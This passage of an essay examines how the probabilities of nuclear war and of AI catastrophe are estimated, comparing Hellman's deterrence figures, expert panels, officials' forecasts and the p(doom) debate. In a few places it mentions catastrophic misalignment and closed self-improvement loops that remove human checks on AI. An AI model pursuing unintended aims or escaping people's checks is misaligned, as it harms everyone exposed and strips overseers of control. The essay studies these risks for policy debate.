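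But Kennedy did not know these things either. They are a reason to raise all of the estimates, and they don't explain why Hellman should keep the high ones and drop the low ones. With Bundy's 1 percent included, the bottom of the range for nuclear use would be 0.02 percent a year instead of 0.2. (Hellman's later chapter gives his 2008 interval for this step as 1 to 50 percent, but his published range requires 10.)

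It is also unclear what the participants were estimating. If Kennedy meant a full-scale nuclear war, Hellman's fourth step discounts Kennedy's figure a second time and the result is too low. If Kennedy meant any war with the Soviet Union, including a conventional one, the result is too high. Hellman recognises both possibilities and thinks they tend to balance.

Hellman calls the estimate a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. It is a lower bound only if his inputs for Cuba are not too high.

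### People and cooling pumps

Hellman does not claim that deterrence works like a reactor. A cooling pump is either working or broken, whereas crises vary by degree, and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. Deterrence also depends on a great many human factors, and no maintenance record gives their failure rates. In October 1973, during the crisis over the Yom Kippur War, the British prime minister asked to speak to President Nixon by telephone, and Henry Kissinger wanted to put him off because Nixon had been "loaded" when he and Kissinger last talked.

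The National Academies add that the people in these scenarios are intelligent and adaptive. A government may take more risks if it believes its opponent will be careful, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not it has a backup.

Hellman's answer is to accept a crude estimate and borrow evidence for the later steps, as one could have done for the Concorde. War games are one possible source. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 exercise that used real American war plans and senior decision-makers, the American side made limited nuclear strikes, expecting Soviet leaders to accept a ceasefire. The Soviet side responded with an enormous salvo, and the initial exchanges killed half a billion simulated people. In 2018 the head of US Strategic Command described another game that ended in global nuclear war. These games show that a plan for limited use can fail. They are much weaker evidence of how often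 it would, because the players know that nobody will die and because most results are secret, so the games we hear about may be the ones that went badly.

His estimates from single incidents have a similar weakness. By one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine gave orders in 1962 to arm a nuclear torpedo after American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around it, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo, since one of the two officers wanted to. But Baum and colleagues report that in other accounts the submarine never came close to launching it. An analyst has to decide which witnesses to believe before assigning a number, and that choice could easily change the number by a factor of ten.

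By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument for a first estimate of the risk of full-scale nuclear war from all causes. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through sixty years of mutual deterrence would have been less than 1 in 500, so 10 percent is almost certainly too high. If it were 0.1 percent, present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war, which he thinks is too optimistic. He therefore settles on 1 percent, meaning roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. Hellman says he has informally polled about a thousand people and the vast majority agreed with both limits.

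The upper limit rests on the record of sixty years without nuclear war, while the lower limit rests largely on a sense that a thousand years is too long. Hellman supports the lower limit in his later chapter by arguing that one major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and that at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war. But if all the danger came from such crises, an annual risk of 0.1 percent would require each to have about a 7 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. With Bundy's figure of 1 percent, the annual risk would be about 0.015 percent, far below Hellman's lower limit. So his simpler argument, like his longer one, depends on a disputed judgment about how dangerous the Cuban crisis was.

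All of these figures are averages over calm and dangerous years. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, but he uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. When one does come, he stops using the constant rate. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published in October, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before the invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk since then to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that means the risk rose from about 1 percent a year to about 17 percent.

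He also argues that the figures need not be accurate to be useful. A modern nuclear power plant has less than a 0.0001 percent chance a year of catastrophic failure, so his 2008 range makes deterrence as dangerous as living among 200 to 5,000 such plants. If we would not accept more risk than one plant poses, he says, even someone whose estimate is a hundred times lower than his should want the risk reduced. At the bottom of his range, though, an estimate a hundred times lower equals the risk of only two plants, which leaves little case for urgency. The comparison also leaves out that a government that gives up deterrence is exposed to whatever its rivals do next, while a town without a reactor can buy its electricity elsewhere.

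### False alarms

The engineering method should work better where the early steps involve machines. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch missiles at the other, believing it was already under attack. Early-warning systems have produced many false alarms, so an analyst can count past cases of this step.

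Barrett and colleagues model calm periods and crises differently. In calm periods, officers must have high confidence that an attack is under way before a leader has to decide whether to retaliate. In a crisis, a positive signal from one sensor system is enough for high confidence, and losing a sensor to apparent enemy action counts as a positive signal. They also assume that an unexplained alarm during a crisis will count as an indication of attack.

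Suppose two independent sensor systems each have a one in a thousand chance of giving a false signal on a particular day. If officers need both signals, the chance of a false warning that day is one in a million. If they need only one, as they might in a crisis, the chance is about one in 500, or two thousand times as high. An estimate that ignored crises would therefore miss most of the danger, even if crises were rare.

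A model of this kind can also identify a remedy, such as a rule that requires both sensors for longer, even if nobody knows the total risk. But it still has to include the chance that a leader who receives a false warning will believe it and launch. No such launch has ever happened, so the analyst must again judge how people would behave.

### A map without a total

Baum and Barrett, with Robert de Neufville, later tried to cover every route to nuclear war by describing 14 connected scenarios in two main groups. In one group, a state knowingly strikes first, perhaps during a conventional war or a crisis. In the other, it mistakes a technical fault, a military exercise or a terrorist's bomb for an enemy attack and strikes first, believing that it is retaliating. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, and matched them to the scenarios.

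They explain what a probability could mean when the event is somebody's decision. A state has some inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with the threats it perceives, and it uses them if that inclination crosses some threshold. Outsiders are unsure of both, but they can assign probabilities to the possible values of each. The probability of nuclear use is then the probability that the inclination is above the threshold. The decision doesn't have to be random. The leader may not know his own threshold either, as Acton suspects of Putin.

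They built the model but declined to put numbers into it, writing that this would have taken "considerable guesswork" and that the results would probably have been badly mistaken. Turning the incidents into a rate requires knowing how close each came to war. Some experts think many of them came very close, while others think none since 1945 did. This disagreement is a problem for estimates based on counts of close calls, but not for those based on Laplace's rule, which needs only the number of years without a war.

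Even without numbers, the model can help identify what a policy might affect. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice is supposed to deter a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. These are separate scenarios, so a government choosing an alert level has to compare the changes in their probabilities. High alert is worth having if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by 0.02 percentage points a year and raises the chance of an accidental launch by 0.01, but not if the figures are reversed. The government can ignore the other scenarios and the total probability, but it has to estimate which of these two changes is larger. Baum and colleagues identify the quantities to estimate but leave the estimates to future research.

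### What the National Academies concluded

In 2008 Hellman and others petitioned scientists to study in detail how likely deterrence is to fail. His proposal eventually led Congress to order a study, which the Defense Department commissioned from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Neither phase of the study included a risk analysis. The committee did not try to assess how large the risk of nuclear war was, so it did not endorse Hellman's estimate or any other.

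The National Academies list nine risk-assessment methods that could be relevant, including probabilistic risk assessment and Hellman's approach of setting extreme limits and narrowing them. But the committee found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and noted that analysts often have only expert opinion. It concluded that a figure for the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance", especially if decision-makers are reluctant or unable to take its uncertainty into account. It was much more favourable to analysing narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to notice radioactive material, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often. The US government, it said, routinely requests and uses analyses of specific problems.

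The National Academies' second-phase report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), requires a reliable analysis to include a realistic and "in principle complete" description of how the present could lead to the outcomes of concern. This standard is hard to meet for nuclear war. The committee's first report named seven classes of scenario, from preventive attack to unauthorised launch, and warned that the list was not exhaustive. Any list will also omit the unforeseen accidents that Pelopidas and Egeland warn about. The omission tends to make the total probability too low, though errors in the estimates for the known routes could outweigh it.

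Hellman and the committee disagree about whether the total matters. Hellman argues that it does, because a measure that would be dangerous at an annual risk of 0.0001 percent might be highly desirable at 1 percent. Suppose a treaty would halve the existing risk of nuclear war but add 0.01 percentage points a year because one side might cheat. If the existing risk is 1 percent a year, the treaty removes 0.5 points and is clearly worth signing. If it is 0.0001 percent, the treaty removes only 0.00005 points and makes war more likely overall.

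A government would not need a precise total to make that choice. The treaty is a good idea anywhere in Hellman's range of 0.3 to 3 percent. But if the risk is 0.015 percent, as follows from Bundy's estimate, the treaty removes only 0.0075 percentage points of risk and adds 0.01, so it is a bad idea. The committee's scepticism is justified if the uncertainty extends that low. The only part of Hellman's argument that excludes so low a figure is his view that Bundy was wrong about 1962.

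### Officials who estimate anyway

Governments cannot wait for this dispute to be resolved. Woodward reported that American intelligence in 2022 put the probability of a Russian nuclear strike at 50 percent if Ukraine trapped the Russian troops at Kherson. Antony Blinken, then the secretary of state, has spoken of the probability rising from 5 to 15 percent.

These figures may be closer than they look. If officials thought there was a 10 to 30 percent chance that Ukraine would trap the troops, a 50 percent chance of a strike in that case would add 5 to 15 percentage points to the overall risk. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukraine could surround its army, so we can't tell whether 50 percent was a good estimate.

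James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, changed his mind about forecasting because of the war. In March 2022 he was publicly sceptical of attempts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use, and he told Scoblic that he couldn't do it even to the nearest order of magnitude. He compared it to forecasting a modern presidential election from the few held before 1804. He called this Knightian uncertainty, and advised people to look for policies that would make nuclear use less likely without trying to estimate by how much.

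The forecasting site Metaculus paid Acton to take part in an exercise on the war in Ukraine. In a 2023 essay for the site, he wrote that he had been wrong about forecasting nuclear use, more about its value than its difficulty. Fear of escalation had shaped President Biden's policy towards Ukraine, so his officials must already have been making assumptions about how likely escalation was. Acton thinks it is better for them to state these assumptions so that colleagues can test them.

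He also came to think that advice about reducing the risk was not enough, because some decisions depend on the size of the risk. Suppose Ukraine wants weapons for a campaign to retake Crimea. An official who sees a 0.01 percent chance that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons can reasonably support sending them, while one who sees a 10 percent chance has good reason to hesitate. Refusing would also carry a nuclear risk, since a victorious Putin might attack a NATO country next.

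Acton still has several objections. He dislikes probabilities with two or three significant figures. He doubts the value of estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over the next fifty years, because the most likely route to one is so hard to identify in advance. Before the war he thought the main danger would be direct NATO intervention, and a year later he thought it was Crimea. He also suspects that officials would find the chance of first use under a given policy more helpful than the chance of dying in London, which Samotsvety had calculated. He wants forecasters to say how uncertain they are, preferably in numbers. Carnegie has since held workshops on forecasts of this kind.

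His argument makes a good case for openness. In Acton's account of the Cuban crisis, the advisers who favoured air strikes treated the chance of escalation as if it were zero. McNamara and others treated the consequences of nuclear war as if they were infinite, and McNamara deliberately set aside what he called "probability logic". On those terms, the two sides had little to discuss. If Dillon had had to give a probability for a nuclear response to an invasion and explain it, somebody might have asked how he knew that the Soviet troops in Cuba had no nuclear weapons. Hellman makes the same point in his Stanford University handout, where he likens arguing about the risk without an analysis to two children shouting "Is too!" and "Is not!"

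However, the fact that officials must make such estimates does not show that the estimates are informative. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger must assume something about his allergies, and she should tell the nurse what she is assuming, but she still doesn't know what he is allergic to. An informative estimate has to vary with the facts. There was some sign of this in 2022, when American officials grew more concerned after intelligence agencies overheard Russian commanders discussing nuclear use. That suggests officials could tell when the danger was growing, but it gives us little reason to trust an estimate of 50 percent over one of 20 percent.

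For some decisions the difference would not have mattered. Telephoning Moscow to warn against a strike carries so little risk that it would have been sensible even at 5 percent. The number matters more when both choices are dangerous, as in the decision about Crimea. Officials would then need to be able to distinguish a probability of 0.01 percent from one of 10 percent. Acton now believes that probabilities of nuclear use can be meaningful, and says that the Metaculus exercise helped to convince him. But he does not report any test of whether he or anyone else can make that distinction.

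## The case against probabilities of AI catastrophe

People who work on AI often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause a disaster, usually human extinction. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 percent and thought this made her an optimist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cites Khan's answer as an example of how differently people interpret the same number.

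Their essay is mainly about human extinction caused by AI. They find only three ways a forecaster could defend a probability of extinction to a sceptic. She can point to similar past cases, derive the figure from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment.

### Neither past cases nor a theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever clearly the right one, and that an event's resemblance to past cases is a matter of degree. A coin toss resembles earlier tosses almost perfectly. An estimate for car accidents might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to match with past cases. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Philip Tetlock argued that a Greek exit could be grouped with withdrawals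 from international agreements, or with forced currency conversions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is far more singular than any of these. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

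Podvig and Stein made the same objection about nuclear war, but there is more historical evidence about nuclear war than about AI catastrophe. Nuclear weapons exist, one state has used them, and historians can study the crises in which others nearly did. The objection is weaker for lesser AI catastrophes, because an AI failure that killed thousands of people might well resemble past industrial accidents or cyberattacks.

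A theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

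Without a reliable physical model, this kind of extrapolation goes wrong quickly. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal applies it to terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. The chance that an attack kills at least x people falls roughly in proportion to x⁻ᵃ. Extending the trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The extension covers about seven orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, so it multiplies the probability by 10⁻⁷ᵃ. But a varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied, which is enough to change the answer by a factor of about thirty billion.

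AI has killed too few people for anyone to fit even a doubtful trend like this one. The closest thing to a theory that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is an estimate of how much computation a human-level AI would need. Several researchers assume it would need about as much as the human brain uses, which they then have to guess. Even with a correct estimate, we would not know whether people could control the system.

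Another approach is to break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, as Hellman did for Cuba. Hellman could at least count crises, and Barrett and colleagues could count false alarms, but in 2024 almost every step on a path to extinction by AI had to be estimated by judgment. titotal illustrates the danger of this method with a forecast from 2015, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent. But the stages were probably correlated, since whatever got Trump through the first few was likely to help him in the rest. Errors also compound, so a forecaster whose estimate is half the true value at each of five steps ends up too low by a factor of 32.

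### Feelings dressed up as numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only "feelings dressed up as numbers". They do not accept judgment as a separate source of evidence, because a good intuition must itself draw on past cases or on an understanding of how things work. In their view, calling an intuition subjective only spares the forecaster from explaining it. They point to the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. One worry was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A more hopeful suggestion was that an AI might look for resources in space rather than on Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches more credible than anyone else's.

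A quantitative model would not remove the guesswork, because the model could be wrong. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but the forecaster thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly mistaken, and that the risk would be 1 percent if it were. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from her two guesses. Pelopidas and Egeland made a similar point about nuclear accidents that nobody has foreseen.

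Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to cardiologists. If doctors with the same training looked at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 percent, we would doubt the doctors. The comparison is a little unfair. We expect cardiologists to agree only because they have seen what happened to many earlier patients, and AI researchers have no such experience. This lack of experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it also makes the researchers' disagreement less surprising.

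Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. The betting argument of Ramsey and Savage therefore does not count against their position. They do not object to academic forecasts of extinction, or to companies that find them useful, and they allow that better evidence could one day make such forecasts reliable enough for governments. They also favour forecasting AI's test scores and economic effects, because the results arrive soon enough to show who forecasts well. Their claim is much less radical than that of Amy Nelson, who called calculations about nuclear war meaningless. It is closer to the view of the National Academies committee, which preferred narrower questions to an overall figure.

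### Why the figures might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses tend to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, so they can reasonably fear that it will do so for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, and that worry may have drawn some of them to forecasting. Nothing would reveal that a group of forecasters overestimated the risk of extinction in the way that a few elections would reveal a bias towards incumbents.

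Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts, also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability p scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. A forecast of 1 percent loses only about 0.01 if the event does not happen, while a forecast of zero loses an infinite amount if it does. They conclude that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end of it.

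More exactly, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the rule rewards her for reporting the mean. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million. The mean is about 0.5 percent, while the midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 10,000. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected losses. If the world faced a hundred separate threats like this one, about fifty of them would carry a 1 percent risk, so we should expect about 0.5 catastrophes, the same as if each threat carried a 0.5 percent risk. Someone who used 1 in 10,000 for each would expect only 0.01. The scoring rule therefore elicits the number a government needs. If that number is too high, the error is in the range the forecaster started with.

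titotal has better evidence that the answers can be inflated. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, the institute first gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal thinks the respondents were anchoring, or letting the numbers in front of them pull their guesses up or down. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge factor, but we can't tell from the survey which it is. AI experts might be less easily swayed than the public.

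Modesty can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. The friend thinks being 99 percent sure that there won't be one would be overconfident, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. titotal points out that the error in a guess at Tanzania's population is limited, because most people could work out that it is between about ten thousand and a billion. The probability of an unlikely event has no such lower limit. Samotsvety's forecasters ran a similar risk when they started by giving each of four nuclear outcomes a 25 percent chance.

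However, titotal also lists biases that would make people underestimate the danger, such as avoiding distressing information and assuming that the future will be like the present. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out such biases because they find them less persuasive, and they argue that the burden of proof falls on those who use high estimates to call for restrictions. That may mean those people have to defend their estimates first, but it does not show that the estimates are too high. Nelson and Montgomery also expected inflated figures, but they thought the Kremlin was raising outsiders' estimates by making threats, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mainly suspect the forecasters.

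### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government cannot ask its citizens to accept a forecast without reasons, the way a gambler can choose to accept a tip for the Kentucky Derby. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it, and only the forecaster can supply the explanation. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which companies release for anyone to download and modify. Much of the burden would fall on the people and companies who benefit from such models, and they could fairly ask how the forecaster arrived at the probability.

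The estimated probability matters a great deal in cost-benefit analysis. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. A 0.01 percent chance amounts to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to make world-changing policy when nobody can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

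The nuclear critics make no closely similar argument. When American officials estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike, they were deciding how to use their own government's weapons and influence, not trying to stop American companies from publishing their work. Questions of consent do arise, but they tend to count against the nuclear-armed states instead, since those states expose everyone else to a risk that most people never agreed to.

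People who think that AI might kill them could reasonably reject a policy of letting companies continue developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the freedom to develop AI as the default, so only those who want restrictions have to justify their position. But if allowing development and restricting it both impose something serious on people who object, both policies need a justification.

The justification can be qualitative. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines government scientists telling the head of their agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but that they can't quantify the risk precisely. He argues that policymakers should still address such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept part of this. They call the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on AI risk "admirably blunt" for not giving figures, although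 they disagree with what it says.

Narayanan and Kapoor also judge likelihood when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Restrictions on AI, like missile defence but unlike locks on warheads, could plausibly lower or raise that risk, so their claim requires some estimate of both effects.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Other critics do object in principle. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the statistician Ben Chugg declined to give a p(doom) because his answer would be a hunch that varied from day to day. He regards probability as a technical tool that works for asteroids, which astronomers can count and whose paths they can explain, but not for nuclear war or AI. If one person puts the chance of nuclear annihilation at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 50, Chugg wants them to discuss incentives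 and arsenals. He thinks they would gain nothing by then agreeing on a new number.

Chugg and his co-host Vaden Masrani particularly object to *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. Masrani says it is misleading to compare a guess about AI with an estimate for volcanoes, whose eruptions geologists can count, as though "probability" meant the same in both cases. He is happy for people to rate the strength of their beliefs out of ten, provided they don't call the ratings probabilities.

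Masrani's warning about the total is fair. AI accounts for more than half of it, and a reader who sees only "1 in 6" can't tell that the risks backed by good data contribute almost nothing. But his scale would do little to help a government divide money between asteroid defence and AI safety. If an adviser rates AI at 8 and asteroids at 2, the government can't tell whether she thinks AI is four times or a hundred thousand times as dangerous as asteroids.

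The physicist David Deutsch, who has strongly influenced both men, has a more general reason for rejecting such estimates. He told the interviewer Joseph Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that the future of civilisation depends on what people will discover, and that nobody can predict what a discovery will be without already having made it. In 1900 nobody could have included nuclear power in a forecast of energy production. Even someone who had somehow learned of it might have predicted no global warming, because she could not have foreseen that an environmental movement would oppose it. In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch applies this argument to probabilities too, and denies that any good explanation can give the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will greatly affect.

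This is a better argument against long-range forecasts of AI than against most forecasts of nuclear war. Whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in October 2022 depended on leaders, armies and warheads that already existed, and hardly at all on what anyone might discover that month. Whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 depends on decades of discoveries about how to build and control it. But Deutsch's conclusion is too strong. A drug company can't know which of its new compounds will work before testing them, but it can estimate how many will from its past results. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such results to use, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection.

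In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch told Walker that a p(doom) describes only the contents of somebody's brain. He also thinks giving one is a trap, because anyone who says even "one in a million" will hear that the end of civilisation would be infinitely bad and that any sacrifice to prevent it is therefore justified. But the trap depends on treating the loss as infinite. If the loss is eight billion lives, a one in a million chance comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify spending some money on safety but not halting AI. In the same conversation, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, was more sympathetic to numbers. He said stating one's confidence as a number can be a useful discipline, although in cases of "spectacular ignorance" it may just mean picking numbers at random.

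### What the probability holds fixed

A reader raised a different problem in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which is that AI risk has no obvious baseline. For asteroids, the natural baseline is how often they would hit the Earth if nobody intervened. If we were sure of deflecting every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Climate scientists can also compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But without human activity there would be no AI and no risk from it, and companies that build AI already try to make it reliable and controllable because customers want that.

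Pinker made a related point when he told Walker that engineers don't design a car and then add brakes and a steering wheel for safety, because a car is supposed to go where the driver wants. Deutsch agreed, at least for present kinds of AI. If they are right, a forecaster can't easily define the baseline risk as the risk from AI that advances without any safety work. But commercial pressure is a weaker safeguard when the harm would fall on people other than the customer, so a forecaster still has to decide whether to include some extra safety work.

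Two researchers might agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction this century if all safety work stops, a 4 percent chance if it continues at its present pace, and a 1 percent chance if governments also act in time, which both expect. If asked for a p(doom), one could answer 10 percent and the other 1 percent without disagreeing about anything. Ord's 1 in 6 accounts for people responding as the dangers grow, but someone who hears only a p(doom) can't tell whether it does too. A low figure could even become too low if officials heard "1 percent" and decided they did not need to act.

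The commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI extinction are entirely useless, because forecasters can state the conditions their estimates depend on, as Samotsvety did when it estimated how likely nuclear war was to spread after a first strike in Ukraine. A government considering a licensing law for AI needs one estimate of the probability with the law and another without it. But if the estimates are 3 percent and 4 percent, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten, the difference between them is informative only if the same errors affect both.

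### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They do not try to quantify probabilities, but they do explain how they think AI catastrophe differs from nuclear war. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Nuclear war is not speculative by that definition. The most speculative danger they discuss, by far, is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does terrible harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

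*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at AI Futures Project, objects to putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them lower priority. The objection has merit. A patient waiting for a biopsy result doesn't know whether she has cancer, and the test will settle the question, but neither fact is a reason to treat the risk as small.

By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were making the argument about legitimacy without discussing probabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already occurred, and a stronger one still if they fall on companies that did not cause the harm or if a government bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They say controls on the spread of nuclear weapons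 were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and they would rather prepare society to withstand attacks. This argument depends less on the size of the risk than their earlier one did, though a delay of a few months would matter more to a government that thought the risk was high.

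Their view of the danger itself has shifted somewhat. In a July 2026 talk, described in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take that possibility seriously. In another 2026 note, he doubted that recursive self-improvement was close, but called a fully closed loop, with no people involved, "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power or superintelligence. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

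A rule against closed loops would restrict companies before any harm had occurred, so by the standard of the May essay it needs a strong justification. Narayanan offers one without giving a probability. He thinks people can stay in control of AI as long as they check its work at enough points, and a closed loop could remove those checks. A company could dispute that reasoning, whereas a bare estimate of 15 percent would give it no reasoning to dispute. But Narayanan must also think a closed loop is likely and dangerous enough to justify a law, and legislators with other risks to deal with will want to know how likely it is.

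## The case for probabilities of AI catastrophe

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in 2024 to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI as Normal Technology. She argues that people make claims about the future all the time, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they call a risk "negligible", and that a number makes such a claim easier to compare, check and revise. She does not claim that anyone can calculate the chance of extinction by AI as astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact.

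### What a number adds to a word

People read phrases such as "highly likely" very differently, and Hickman points to a survey in which Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to such phrases. Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines experts reporting that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, so a space agency needs to know how unlikely the experts think a Mars landing is. It might plan differently for a 5 percent chance than for a 25 percent chance, though both count as unlikely. For AI catastrophe, even whole percentages are too coarse, since one in a thousand and one in a million both round to zero.

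Numbers can also expose a mistake, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines one person who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first, who gave such an attack a 1 percent chance, might then raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the second, who gave it an 80 percent chance, might raise theirs only to 10.2 percent.

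The first person's figures contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. This helps Hickman's case, though she doesn't mention it. Anyone can find the mistake with one multiplication, but a critic couldn't check a claim that the risk is "negligible" today and would be "worrying" after an attack.

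Hickman also values being able to watch an estimate change. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Foreign Policy reported that Russia probably wouldn't invade, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent to 45 and then 70. But those forecasters were following an army that was already gathering, and they found out within weeks whether Russia would invade. If a researcher's p(doom) rises from 5 to 10 percent, we learn that she is more worried, but she still has to explain why.

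A probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. Alexander accepts this. He would give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a fair coin and to one he suspects is biased, if he didn't know which way. He says the percentage describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50 percent for a coin we know to be fair, but 11 in 12 for a coin if we had thought every possible bias equally likely. A government deciding whether to pay for more research before it regulates AI needs to know whether new evidence would change a 10 percent estimate as easily as it changes the estimate for the second coin.

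Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls this answer "insane". The answer has the same flaw as Samotsvety's four nuclear outcomes, because it depends on how many outcomes the person lists. But Alexander's case doesn't depend on this claim. He says that nobody is so ignorant, since we all know that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

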